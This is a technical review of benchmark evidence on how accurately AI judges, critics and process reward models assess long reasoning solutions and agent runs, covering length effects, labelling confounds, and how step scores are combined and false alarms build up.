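| Judge | Balanced accuracy, Hard2Verify | Balanced accuracy, DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.2% | 59.8% |

On DeltaBench, GPT-5.4 caught 62.5% of the faulty sections and wrongly flagged about 39% of the sound ones, for an informedness of 0.24. On Hard2Verify, its informedness was 0.68. The solutions in Hard2Verify come from frontier models and answer very hard problems, so the higher score there is probably not due to easier material.

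Differences in labelling are a more likely reason for accuracy to fall with length. DeltaBench's official scoring treats a section as faulty if annotators found an error in it or considered it not useful. A judge that looks only for errors will miss sections that are error-free but not useful. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) points out that the labels also leave out errors that the solution may have corrected later. If a judge reports one of these real mistakes, it counts as a false alarm. Longer chains of thought have more room for both useless sections and corrected mistakes, so measured accuracy could fall with length even if the judge did its job equally well at every length.

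The official scoring also ignores any section a judge flags after the last annotated one. With all sections pooled, GPT-5.4's F1 is 46.2% under that rule and 26.9% when every flag counts. Scores on DeltaBench are therefore better for comparing judges with one another than for estimating how many errors a judge would find in practice.

Wang and colleagues give no breakdown by length, so it is unknown whether newer critics still decline between 3,000 and 7,000 tokens. They do report that Claude Opus 4.6 returned an empty response for ten of the longest solutions, even after several retries, and they left these out of the comparison. Reading the whole solution at once may cause some of the difficulty. In *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025), GPT-4o-mini did better on DeltaBench with a method that checks one claim at a time, though the method was no longer ahead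 with the smaller Qwen3-4B.

### Rating and comparing long documents

LongJudgeBench, which Chen and colleagues published in June 2026, covers a wider range of tasks. Its six datasets contain research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, medical reviews and worked solutions. Human annotators, mostly with relevant expertise, supplied the correct verdicts. For two of the datasets, the judge scores each report separately. Chen and colleagues then pair reports on the same question and check whether the judge gave the higher score to the one the annotators preferred. A tie counts as wrong unless the annotators also had the two reports tied.

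To study the effect of length, the team tested four of the stronger judges (Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6) without a reference answer or a rubric (a list of grading criteria). They split each dataset into quarters by length and compared accuracy from the shortest quarter to the longest. A pair's length was the average length of its two documents. For each dataset, the table shows the direction of any change in accuracy as length increased, the approximate number of distinct pairs or solutions per quarter, and the four judges' average accuracy over all lengths.

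| Dataset and task | Median length (tokens) | Cases per quarter | Average accuracy | Change with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealDeepResearch: score research reports | 9,610 | 1,200 | 0.46 | falls |
| SurGE: rank four scientific surveys by structure | 35,949 | 61 | 0.69 | falls |
| VerifyBench: decide whether the final answer is correct | 1,693 | 79 | 0.58 | falls |
| DeepResearch Bench: score research reports | 9,605 | 75 | 0.60 | peaks in the second quarter |
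| WritingPreferenceBench: choose the better creative text | 2,179 | 66 | 0.58 | no fall, and a rise for some judges |
| MA: choose the more insightful medical review | 4,516 | 22 | 0.51 | no consistent direction |

On the first three datasets, the accuracy of all four judges declined in broadly the same way. On DeepResearch Bench, all four were more accurate in the second quarter than in the first or the last. Chen and colleagues conclude that the effect of length depends on the dataset, and reject the general rule that judges are less accurate on longer solutions.

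The small datasets can't support much detail. MA has 180 items, or 45 per quarter, but these are 90 comparisons shown in both orders, so a quarter holds only about 22 different comparisons. Sampling error alone could move a quarter's accuracy by about 20 points either way. SurGE has 82 ranking tasks, about 20 per quarter, and each ranking yields six pairs. The roughly 61 pairs per quarter are not independent, since all the pairs come from 41 topics.

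SurGE's decline probably has little to do with length. Each topic has four surveys, one written by humans and three by AI systems. The simplest system's surveys average 2,156 tokens, the human ones 23,419, and those from the two more elaborate systems 42,429 and 47,028. The pairs with the lowest average length therefore tend to match the simplest system against the human survey, which should be much easier to judge than the two elaborate systems against each other, the typical match among the longest pairs. The judge also ranks all four surveys together, so it reads roughly 115,000 tokens per topic whichever pair is later scored.

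VerifyBench is closest to the work of a verifier, but its longer solutions may be for harder problems or come from the stronger of the 22 models that wrote them. Either could explain the decline in accuracy. The accuracies are also not corrected for the share of wrong answers in each quarter.

In LongJudgeBench, RealDeepResearch provides the strongest evidence of a decline in accuracy because it has by far the most pairs. But the pairs come from only 40 research questions, and the 16 reports on each question differ in the system that wrote them and the style of the prompt. Some prompts deliberately induced hidden logical flaws. If certain systems or prompts produce longer reports, the quarters differ in system or prompt as well as length.

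The datasets without a decline are also weak evidence that length is harmless. On MA, the four judges' average accuracy was 0.51, close to chance, so it could hardly fall further. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of the two texts in creative writing pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave contradictory verdicts on 62% of the pairs and Qwen3-Max on 43%. A judge that always picks the text in the same position is right in one order and wrong in the other, so its accuracy is exactly 50% at any length. Kimi-K2.6 gave contradictory verdicts on only 10.6% of the pairs but was no more accurate than the others, perhaps because taste in writing varies so much.

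Chen and colleagues count a missing verdict as a wrong one. Some judges gave no verdict because the text exceeded their input limit, and others refused for safety reasons, mainly on questions about criminal law in RealDeepResearch. Counting these cases as failures makes sense for anyone who needs a verdict, but exceeding the input limit is different from misjudging a document. Longer texts are also more likely to exceed the limit, so measured accuracy can fall with length even if the judges' assessments don't get worse. This probably had only a small effect on the quarters, since most overflows occurred when references and rubrics were added to the input, and the length test used neither.

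### Long answers that miss the point

Two cases from LongJudgeBench show how a judge can go wrong on a long document. In the first, a user asks how to simulate an external electric field in the chemistry program Gaussian for a catalyst whose molecular orientation is uncertain. The hard part is choosing the field's direction. The answer is about 12,000 tokens long and covers the program's syntax and other general topics at length, but it has only a few sentences on the direction. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87.

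In the second case, the user asks about Streamable HTTP, a method for sending data between programs. The answer, about 14,000 tokens long, mostly describes a different streaming method. Qwen3-Max treated the two methods as the same and scored the answer 8.85, while the human score was 5.37.

Chen and colleagues attribute the first mistake to superficial coverage, where a long, well-organised text full of background looks complete. A preference for length would have a similar effect. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that judges of medical answers scored longer ones higher, even when the answers were to the same question. In one of its two datasets, doubling the length was associated with a score 0.59 higher and a ranking 1.31 places better. Scoring longer answers higher is not necessarily an error, but in the two LongJudgeBench cases the human scores show that the judge was too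 generous. Two selected examples can't establish how often this happens, or whether a short answer with the same fault would have fared better.

### What references and rubrics change

Chen and colleagues gave judges a reference, a rubric or both to test whether more information helps. The next table shows the average accuracy of eight judges: GPT-5.2, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-32B with and without extended reasoning, and the four from the length test.

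| Dataset | Neither | Rubric | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerifyBench | 0.549 | 0.547 | 0.817 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 0.548 | 0.708 | 0.627 |
| RealDeepResearch | 0.418 | 0.479 | 0.421 |
| SurGE, structure | 0.545 | 0.618 | 0.609 |
| SurGE, content | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.543 |
| WritingPreferenceBench | 0.577 | 0.578 | none available |
| MA | 0.516 | 0.476 | 0.503 |

Adding a reference answer on VerifyBench produced the largest gain. GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.402 to 0.798 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 0.598 to 0.892. GPT-5.2, which had the best result without a reference, gained less, from 0.709 to 0.823. Without a reference, the judges did poorly mostly because they lacked a reliable way to tell whether the answer was right. Length can't have been the main reason, since the solutions were equally long in both conditions.

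A rubric helped more than a reference on research reports, which have no single right answer. The experts on DeepResearch Bench had scored reports on comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well they followed instructions, and a judge given those criteria can apply them too. Rubrics made verdicts worse on survey content and medical insight, perhaps because these judgements depend more on knowledge of the subject than on knowledge of the criteria. Overall, judges given both a rubric and a reference did no better than judges given only a reference (0.579 against 0.587).

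The length test did not include references or rubrics. If long solutions are hard to judge mainly because their problems are hard to solve, giving the judge a reference should flatten the decline in accuracy on VerifyBench. If the decline persisted, the judge might be having trouble finding or reading the final answer in a long text.

### Why the two benchmarks can both be right

If a long solution has one faulty section and a judge carefully examines only a random half of the sections, it has a 50% chance of reaching the error. The judge also has to decide whether each section is faulty, so at a fixed false alarm rate, each additional sound section adds to the expected number of wrong flags. DeltaBench tests judges on this kind of section-by-section checking.

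Rating a report for organisation or readability differs from searching it for errors because the evidence is spread through the whole text. Half of a badly organised report will usually look badly organised too, and a longer report gives the judge more evidence. Comparing two documents tolerates even more error, since the judge can misread both and still choose the better one. There is little reason to expect length to affect accuracy in these tasks as it does in the search for errors, and LongJudgeBench finds no single relation between length and accuracy even among its own tasks.

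The electric-field answer falls between the two. The task was to rate a report, but the right score depended on a few sentences about the direction of the field amid 12,000 tokens of competent general material. If this explanation is correct, length should reduce accuracy most when the verdict depends on a small part of the text, whether the judge is checking a proof or grading a report. Testing this would require padded versions of the same document, which neither benchmark has.

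## What vision-language judges do on short and long solutions

A vision-language judge has to check a solution against both the image and the solution's own earlier steps. Most of the evidence on how such judges handle longer solutions comes from two benchmarks, M-JudgeBench and VisualProcessBench. In M-JudgeBench, a judge picks the correct one of two solutions, with short and long solutions in separate groups. Judges score lower on the long solutions, but much of that gap may come from which models wrote the solutions. In VisualProcessBench, a judge gives a verdict on every step. Many judges do this poorly even at ordinary lengths, and the main result tables group scores by problem source instead of by length.

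### How M-JudgeBench pairs solutions

Chen and colleagues published M-JudgeBench in March 2026. It contains 3,712 pairs of solutions to questions about images. The questions come from a pool of 3,276 taken from seven existing tests of reasoning. Of the four models that wrote the solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 wrote only short ones, while Seed1.6-VL and GLM-4.5V wrote both short ones and long ones with explicit thinking. The models answered at several temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is), which produced right and wrong answers to the same question.

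GPT-4.1 extracted the final answers and compared them with the reference answers. In most pairs, one solution has the right answer and the other a wrong one. "Long" describes a style of solution here, and Chen and colleagues give no token counts for either style. The benchmark can therefore show whether accuracy differs between the two styles, but not how it changes from, say, 1,000 tokens to 5,000.

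Pairs of two short or two long solutions are the most useful for studying length. The published percentages imply 326 short and 337 long pairs in which one model wrote both solutions, and 297 short and 404 long pairs in which two different models wrote them. The table gives accuracy in percent for eight of the 20 judges, counting GPT-5 and GLM-4.5V twice because Chen and colleagues tested them with and without thinking.

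| Judge | One writer, short | One writer, long | Two writers, short | Two writers, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.6 | 70.0 | 87.2 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5-chat (no thinking) | 61.0 | 56.7 | 72.7 | 61.1 |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 56.8 | 58.5 | 67.7 | 62.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.4 | 53.1 | 58.6 | 60.6 |
| GLM-4.5V with thinking | 61.4 | 51.3 | 77.8 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.7 | 58.8 | 80.8 | 61.9 |
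| Qwen3-VL-2B | 46.9 | 60.5 | 59.9 | 53.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 52.5 | 41.5 | 68.7 | 33.2 |
| Average of all 20 | 55.9 | 54.4 | 66.2 | 55.6 |

With two writers, 19 of the 20 judges were less accurate on long pairs, and the average fall was 10.6 points. The largest falls are unlikely to be due to sampling error. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 14.7 points, with a 95% margin of about 6 either way, and GPT-5-chat lost 11.6, with a margin of about 7. GPT-4.1-mini was the only judge to improve, by 2 points, which is well within its margin.

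With one writer, the pattern almost disappears. Eleven judges were less accurate on long pairs than on short ones and nine were more accurate, with accuracy falling by 1.5 points on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 3.6 points and GPT-5-chat lost 4.4, both within the margin of error of about 7 points.

### Why the writers matter

Judges average 66% accuracy on short pairs with two writers and between 54% and 56% on the other three groups. Length doesn't seem to be the main problem, because judges do about as well on long pairs from a single writer as on short ones. The question is therefore why short pairs with two writers are so easy.

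One possible reason is that a judge can pick the right solution by recognising which model wrote it. If one model is right in 75% of its pairs with another, a judge that always picks the better model's style will score 75% without checking anything. Chen and colleagues print an example that a judge could get right from the tone alone. The numbers inside triangles, circles and squares follow a rule, and one number is missing. Gemini 2.5 Pro finds that the numbers in the triangles add up to 33, as do those in the circles, and correctly answers 6. GPT-4.1 tries several sequences, drops one because it gives a negative number, and answers "likely 1".

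Such clues may be weaker in the long pairs, because those solutions come only from Seed1.6-VL and GLM-4.5V and because trial and error is normal in long reasoning, whether or not it reaches the right answer. The short pairs also include solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its 87.2% accuracy as a judge may partly reflect a preference for its own solutions. That can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3-VL-8B wrote none of the solutions and still scored 80.8%.

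The long pairs probably also use harder questions. A question can supply a long pair only if the long-reasoning models answered it both correctly and incorrectly. Questions that a model still gets wrong after extended thinking are likely to be harder than those that a model gets wrong when writing briefly. A judge that tries to solve the problem itself would then do worse on the long pairs for reasons unrelated to their length.

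When both solutions in a pair come from the same writer, the judge can't use the writer's identity as a clue. These pairs therefore give a better comparison, though the short and long groups still have different sets of writers. The average judge is only six points above chance on the short pairs, so its accuracy has little room to fall on the long ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest judge, has more room, and its result is compatible with anything from a 10-point fall to a 3-point rise, which rules out a large fall but not a moderate one.

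Qwen3-VL-2B is the most striking exception: it gains 13.6 points on long pairs from one writer. It started slightly below chance, and a small model is unlikely to follow long arguments better than short ones. The gain may come from a preference for shorter solutions, which Qwen3-VL-2B does show when the difference in length is large. The two solutions in a long pair are only roughly equal in length, and wrong answers tend to be longer even among answers to the same question, so a judge that prefers the shorter text would often be right by accident.

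The same mechanism, in reverse, could help explain the results of MiMo-VL-7B, which prefers long solutions and falls to 33.2% on long pairs with two writers. A judge that merely failed to understand the solutions would score around 50%, so this one must either favour something that is more common in the wrong solutions or often fail to return a usable verdict.

### Verdicts without written checks

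The prompt for general-purpose judges in M-JudgeBench lists five criteria, starting with a correct final answer, and requires a decision without any explanation. A judge without a thinking mode therefore has to choose before writing out any reasoning, however long the solutions are. A critic model that writes out its checks might do better on both short and long solutions.

Results were mixed for the two models tested both with and without thinking. With thinking, GLM-4.5V gained 4 points on short pairs from one writer and 9 on short pairs from two, but only 0.3 and 3 points on the corresponding long pairs. GPT-5 lost 4 to 5 points on short pairs and gained about 2 on long ones. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

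Training models specifically as judges also gave no clear advantage. The three dedicated judge models scored between 51% and 56% on long pairs, while the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B scored 59% and 62%. Chen and colleagues conclude that a judge's accuracy depends strongly on how well the underlying model understands images and text. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to the abilities of the strongest models at the end of 2026.

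### When one solution is long and the other short

M-JudgeBench has 650 pairs of one short and one long solution. The short solution is right in half of the pairs and the long one in the other half. The next table shows how often a judge chose the long solution, assuming that it always chose one of the two. The difference between the columns corresponds to informedness.

| Judge | Chose the long solution when it was right | Chose it when it was wrong | Difference (points) |
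|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.5% | 38.8% | 35.7 |
| GPT-5-chat | 76.9% | 57.9% | 19.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.4% | 66.5% | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o | 52.6% | 39.4% | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.0% | 34.8% | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 40.3% | 23.1% | 17.2 |

Twelve of the 20 judges leaned towards the long solution and eight towards the short one, although they were prompted not to prefer longer reasoning by default. GPT-5-chat and Qwen3-VL-4B leaned in opposite directions but were about equally good at telling which solution was right. Some of the judges' preference may again be for particular models' solutions rather than for length, because half of the models wrote no long solutions.

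Training can change a judge's length bias without changing its accuracy on solutions of similar length. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B on about 142,000 existing preference pairs. Afterwards it almost always picked the shorter solution, choosing the longer one in only 6.5% of the cases where the longer one was right and about 2% of the cases where it was wrong. Its accuracy on pairs of similar length barely changed, from 59.0% to 58.9%, so a test using only such pairs would have missed the change in bias.

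Another 960 pairs set a bare correct answer, such as "Final Answer: 6", against a full but wrong solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct answer in 23.3% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 4.4% and Qwen3-VL-8B in 2.7%. The lack of reasoning in the bare answers probably matters more than their length, although Chen and colleagues present these pairs as a test of length bias. Qwen3-VL-4B prefers the shorter of two worked solutions, yet it picked the bare answer only 3.5% of the time.

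These are also questions that all four writing models got wrong. A judge that works out the answer itself is likely to make a similar mistake and then find a solution that agrees with it. LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B has the best score in this group, 35.5%, but it was near chance on everything else and probably guessed more evenly. Because these pairs make up a quarter of the benchmark, they distort the overall scores. Without them, GPT-4.1's accuracy rises from 50.4%, which looks like guessing, to 66.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rises from 64.8% to 79.2%.

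### Planted errors that are easy to find

The last 738 pairs test whether a judge detects faulty reasoning behind a correct answer. Chen and colleagues chose relatively easy questions and had a model insert a small error into a sound solution without changing its final answer. The error was a misreading of the image, a logical flaw or a slip such as a wrong digit. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the original in 99.2% of the pairs with a misreading, 97.5% of those with a logical flaw and 92.5% of those with a slip. GPT-4.1 scored 93.6%, 97.1% and 83.7%, respectively.

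These scores are far higher than those for choosing between a right and a wrong answer, but the pairs make the task much easier than it is in practice. The two texts are almost identical, so a judge can find the disputed passage by comparing them, and then only has to decide which version is right. A verifier with a single solution has no second text to compare it with, so the scores may not show how well vision-language judges find errors in a chain of reasoning.

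A judge can sometimes reject an altered solution without looking at the image, because the solution contradicts itself. One question shows a family tree and asks how a disease is inherited. The original solution correctly describes person 4 as an affected daughter, and the altered one changes "daughter" to "son". Both versions later rule out one type of inheritance because person 4 is female, which contradicts the altered description.

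### Step-by-step verdicts in VisualProcessBench

VisualProcessBench presents one solution at a time, so a judge can't find an error by comparing two solutions. Wang and colleagues collected 2,866 solutions to problems with images, most of them mathematical, and had people label all 26,950 steps, an average of 9.4 per solution. Annotators marked 16,585 steps as correct, 7,691 as incorrect and 2,674 as neutral, which means the step contains no reasoning or adds no information. The scoring leaves out neutral steps.

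The main score is macro-F1, which here is the average of the F1 scores for recognising correct steps and for recognising incorrect steps. Wang and colleagues give 50 as the score for random guessing. A judge that called every step correct would score about 41, because its F1 on incorrect steps would be zero.

Most open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters scored close to chance in the original 2025 test. The next table compares those results with the ones in *Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026). The last two rows are process reward models trained for this kind of task, and the others are general-purpose models.

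| Judge | Macro-F1, 2025 paper | Macro-F1, 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | | 67.1 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Vision | | 62.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.3 | |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | | 58.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.9 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.0 | |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 48.0 | |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.4 | |
| VisualPRM (8B) | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| EVPV-PRM (7B) | | 67.5 |

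The small models score low mainly because they approve too many steps. InternVL2.5-8B had an F1 of 76.8 for correct steps and 19.2 for incorrect ones. If those figures pool all the steps, they imply that it flagged roughly 14% of the incorrect steps and 13% of the correct ones. Its informedness would then be about 0.01, meaning it was almost as likely to flag a correct step as an incorrect one.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best general-purpose judge in the 2026 comparison and reached 68.6 with an added procedure that checks claims about the image separately. That is a real improvement over the 2025 scores, but the judge is still far from reliable. Differences of a few points between papers mean little, since Qwen2.5-VL-72B and GPT-4o-mini each scored 3 to 4 points lower in the second paper than in the first, presumably because of the prompt or other details of the test.

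General-purpose models are also hard to compare fairly with PRMs because a PRM's result depends on the cut-off for flagging a step. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, chose one cut-off per model to maximise F1. This favours PRMs, since a general-purpose model that answers "correct" or "incorrect" gets no such adjustment. Training alone doesn't guarantee a high score. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, reported 62.2 in October for a new PRM, about 2.4 points above a standard one but below Gemini 2.5 Pro.

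### What weak step-checking means for choosing answers

A judge that approves nearly everything is of little use in best-of-N selection. Wang and colleagues had InternVL2.5-8B write eight solutions per problem. Average accuracy over seven tests was 33.0% when the solution was chosen at random, 33.2% with InternVL2.5-8B as the judge, 34.2% with the much larger InternVL2.5-78B, and 41.1% with VisualPRM. The general-purpose models gave most solutions similar scores, which provided little basis for choosing among them.

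Li and colleagues found the same weakness in newer small models when they chose among 16 solutions on four tests. Three untrained InternVL models improved accuracy by 1.0 to 1.7 points over a single attempt, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered it by 1.2. After standard PRM training, the three InternVL models improved it by 4.6 to 7.8 points. Because the solutions stayed the same, their length alone can't explain the untrained models' poor results.

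Judges with accuracy this close to chance can't show a decline as solutions get longer. Only stronger judges, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, could show one, and there are far fewer results for them.

### Length in VisualProcessBench

A quarter of the solutions in VisualProcessBench have 137 words or fewer, the median is 193, and another quarter have 552 or more. The large gap between the median and the top quarter suggests that a distinct group of solutions is much longer than the rest. QvQ-72B-Preview, a model built for extended visual reasoning, wrote 825 of the 2,866 solutions (29%) and probably accounts for most of that group. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and InternVL2.5-78B wrote the others. Splitting the benchmark by length would therefore come close to comparing QvQ's solutions with those of the other models.

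Length is also tied to difficulty. The share of incorrect steps is lower in the first three steps and then rises with step number. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to harder problems needing more steps. The share drops sharply beyond step 15, but few solutions are that long, so the drop may be due to chance. A change in the share of incorrect steps would also change F1, even if the judges' ability to check steps stayed the same.

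The labels may be less reliable for long solutions. Thirteen people labeled the steps in three days, or about 690 steps per person per day, which is one every 42 seconds in an eight-hour day. They had the correct final answer, and the research team reviewed about 10% of the solutions in each batch. Still, checking a step late in a 600-word solution takes longer than checking one in a 100-word solution, and tired or hurried annotators would probably miss more errors in the long one.

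The benchmark could still show how a judge's accuracy changes with solution length, without any new labelling, if an evaluator compared longer and shorter solutions by the same writer. Having several solutions to each problem would be even better. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this for models that solve problems. It takes five answers to each question, ranks them by length and calculates accuracy at each rank. Giving the same five answers to a judge would extend the method to verification.

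PRMs may have trouble with longer solutions because their training examples are shorter than the solutions in the benchmark. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that solutions in a widely used training set average 5.6 steps, compared with 9.4 in VisualProcessBench. Only 3.6% of the training steps are labeled incorrect, while people marked 32% of the non-neutral benchmark steps as incorrect. Some of that difference in error rates comes from the lenient automatic labels in the training set. A PRM trained on this set learns from few long solutions and few errors, so a decline on long solutions could reflect its training more than any general difficulty with length. This explanation applies less directly to a general-purpose judge, which has not been trained on that set.

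### Runs with hundreds of steps and images

Computer-use agents, which operate programs through the screen, produce much more material for a judge to check. A geometry solution usually relies on one image, however many steps it has, but an agent's run may add a screenshot at every step, so the visual input grows along with the text.

*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tests whether judges agree with people about such runs. At every step, the judge identifies the agent's current subgoal and decides whether it is feasible and whether the agent has made progress on it or completed it. A run can have hundreds of steps and tens of subgoals. The final design puts an entire run into one request, which can contain hundreds of screenshots and about 500 megabytes of data. The researchers got this to work only with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. At this length, many judges are limited first by how much input they can accept.

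*AgentHorizon* (2026) distinguishes a direct judge, which receives a fixed record of the whole run in one request, from an agentic judge, which can use tools to look up particular moments. One run in its test has 195 steps. In an example of a hidden failure, an agent doesn't draw a shape as requested but then recolours and exports it correctly. Most of the run looks successful, so the judge has to check the drawing itself to find the mistake.

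Depending on how steps are labelled, such a missed error can lead to more wrong step judgments in a long run. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) evaluates agents that work with several kinds of media, and its human labels carry errors forward. Once a step is wrong, later steps that depend on it also count as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake or starts an independent part of the task. If a judge misses an error that affects the next 40 steps, it may get all 40 wrong, whereas missing an error near the end of the run would affect only a few. Step accuracy could therefore fall in longer runs even if judges missed the original errors no more often. Of the five judges tested, GPT-5.5 agreed best with the human step labels, ahead of GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worse.

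## How single errors get lost as steps accumulate

A verifier can judge individual steps equally well in long and short solutions and still be less accurate about long solutions as a whole. If the verifier averages step scores, one bad step hardly changes the average of fifty (error dilution), so faulty solutions get through. If it instead rejects any solution containing a step it considers wrong, every extra step is another chance of a false alarm, so it rejects more sound solutions. The catch rate and the false alarm rate together can show which of the two is happening.

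### Averages, products and minimums

Suppose a PRM scores every good step 0.95 and every bad step 0.10. One bad step among *n* lowers the average score by 0.85/*n*, which is 0.17 in a 5-step solution and 0.017 in a 50-step one. The table compares the average with three other ways of combining the scores. The geometric mean is the *n*th root of the scores' product.

| Rule | 5 steps, sound | 5 steps, one bad | 50 steps, sound | 50 steps, one bad |
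|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.933 |
| Geometric mean | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Product | 0.77 | 0.081 | 0.077 | 0.0081 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

Because step scores vary, a gap of 0.017 can be too small to reveal the error. A sound 50-step solution whose steps score 0.93 each, perhaps because its style is unusual, would lose to the faulty one at 0.933, and averaging over more steps would not remove such a consistent difference. Random variation does partly cancel out in a long average, so if scores vary independently, the error is about three times harder to detect at 50 steps than at 5, rather than ten times.

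The product gives the faulty solution about a tenth of the score of a sound one of the same length. But it also shrinks with every step, so the sound 50-step solution (0.077) scores below the faulty 5-step one (0.081). A fixed cut-off for the product would therefore reject long solutions almost regardless of quality. Lightman and colleagues mention that the product is slightly biased against solutions with more steps. In their test, selecting solutions by the product solved 78.2% of the problems, and selecting by the minimum solved 77.6%. The difference may be so small because best-of-N selection compares solutions to the same problem, which tend to be closer in length than solutions to different problems.

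Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, tested how much the product favors solutions with a missing step. He took sets of 32 solutions to each problem, deleted one step from a solution without changing its final answer, and put the edited copy back among the others. Across seven PRMs and two sets of mathematics problems, the deletion changed which solution was selected more often under the product than under the geometric mean, by an average of 9.6 percentage points. The difference was much smaller for the Qwen PRM (1.3 and 2.0 points) and could be due to chance. On the unedited solutions, the Qwen PRM's choices were equally accurate under both rules for grade-school problems (89.4%) and almost equally accurate for harder ones (74.4% with the product, 73.8% with the geometric mean). The two rules often selected different solutions, but usually both were correct.

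Using the minimum step score keeps the other steps from diluting a low score, and the minimum doesn't automatically shrink with length. But a single mistaken low score determines the result. If a PRM wrongly scores one in fifty correct steps at 0.10, a correct 5-step solution has a 10% chance of containing such a step, and a correct 50-step solution has a 64% chance.

Experiments don't show that one rule for combining step scores is always best. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) reports a slight advantage for the average over the minimum, although the researchers chose the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof. For questions about tables, *Exploring Generative Process Reward Modeling for Semi-Structured Data* (2025) finds that irrelevant steps can hide the decisive ones in a plain average. Giving the final steps more weight improved results by 1.1 to 4.6 points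 on four tests. For problems with images, VisualPRM averages its step scores, while *Grounding the Score*, by Wang and colleagues, uses the geometric mean so that one misread premise lowers the overall score more.

The right way to combine step scores also depends on what they measure. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) recommends the product or the minimum when each score is the probability that the step is correct. Many PRMs instead learn from automatic labels that record how often a model reaches the right answer when it continues from that step. These scores all estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, so multiplying them counts much of the same uncertainty repeatedly, and using the last step's score works better.

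Dilution also depends on how the PRM scores the steps after an error. In the triangle problem, steps 4 and 5 rely on the misread tick marks in step 3. If the PRM scores all three steps 0.10, the average falls to 0.44 instead of 0.78. An early error that affects everything after it is therefore easy to see in an average, even in a long solution. Dilution is worst for an error near the end, or for one that few later steps use.

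A general-purpose critic doesn't calculate an average, so this arithmetic doesn't apply to it directly. An error might still get lost in a similar way if the critic bases a single verdict on its overall impression of the text. A critic that must approve every step can raise false alarms instead.

### How false alarms build up

Let *d* be the probability that a verifier rejects a bad step and *f* the probability that it rejects a good one. Assume that its verdicts on different steps are independent and that it rejects a solution if it rejects any step. A sound solution with *n* steps passes with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*, because the verifier must accept every step. A solution with one bad step passes with probability (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)^(*n* − 1), because the verifier must miss the bad step and accept the other *n* − 1.

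Informedness, the catch rate minus the false alarm rate, equals the difference between these two probabilities:

(1 − *f*)^*n* − (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)^(*n* − 1) = (*d* − *f*)(1 − *f*)^(*n* − 1)

The first factor is the verifier's informedness on a single step, and the second shrinks with length. For a verifier that rejects 70% of bad steps and 2% of good ones, the results are:

| Steps | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Informedness |
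|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72% | 10% | 0.63 |
| 20 | 80% | 33% | 0.46 |
| 50 | 89% | 64% | 0.25 |

The catch rate rises with length, although the verifier is no better at detecting the error. It still rejects the bad step 70% of the time, but at 50 steps it rejects another 19% of faulty solutions only because it flags a good step as wrong. An evaluator who tested only faulty solutions would mistakenly conclude that the verifier improves with length.

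How fast informedness declines as steps are added depends heavily on *f*, the rate at which the judge flags correct steps. Informedness halves about every 34 steps when *f* is 2%, and about every 690 when it is 0.1%. Vision-language judges can have much higher rates. InternVL2.5-8B flagged roughly 13% of the correct steps in VisualProcessBench. If its verdicts on each step were independent, it would reject 71% of correct nine-step solutions.

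Because false alarms accumulate, the best strictness for a verifier depends on the length of the solution. Suppose a more lenient setting lowers the verifier's false alarm rate per step from 2% to 0.2%, but also lowers the share of bad steps it rejects from 70% to 50%. Informedness drops from 0.63 to 0.49 on 5-step solutions but rises from 0.25 to 0.45 on 50-step solutions. A verifier tuned on short solutions may therefore do badly on long ones because its cut-off is too strict for them.

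Having several errors in a solution offsets only part of the decline in informedness with length. With three bad steps, the chance of missing all three is 0.3³, or 0.027, which raises informedness at 50 steps from 0.25 to 0.35. More errors can hardly raise it further, because the verifier still rejects 64% of sound solutions, which limits informedness to 0.36 even if it rejects every faulty one.

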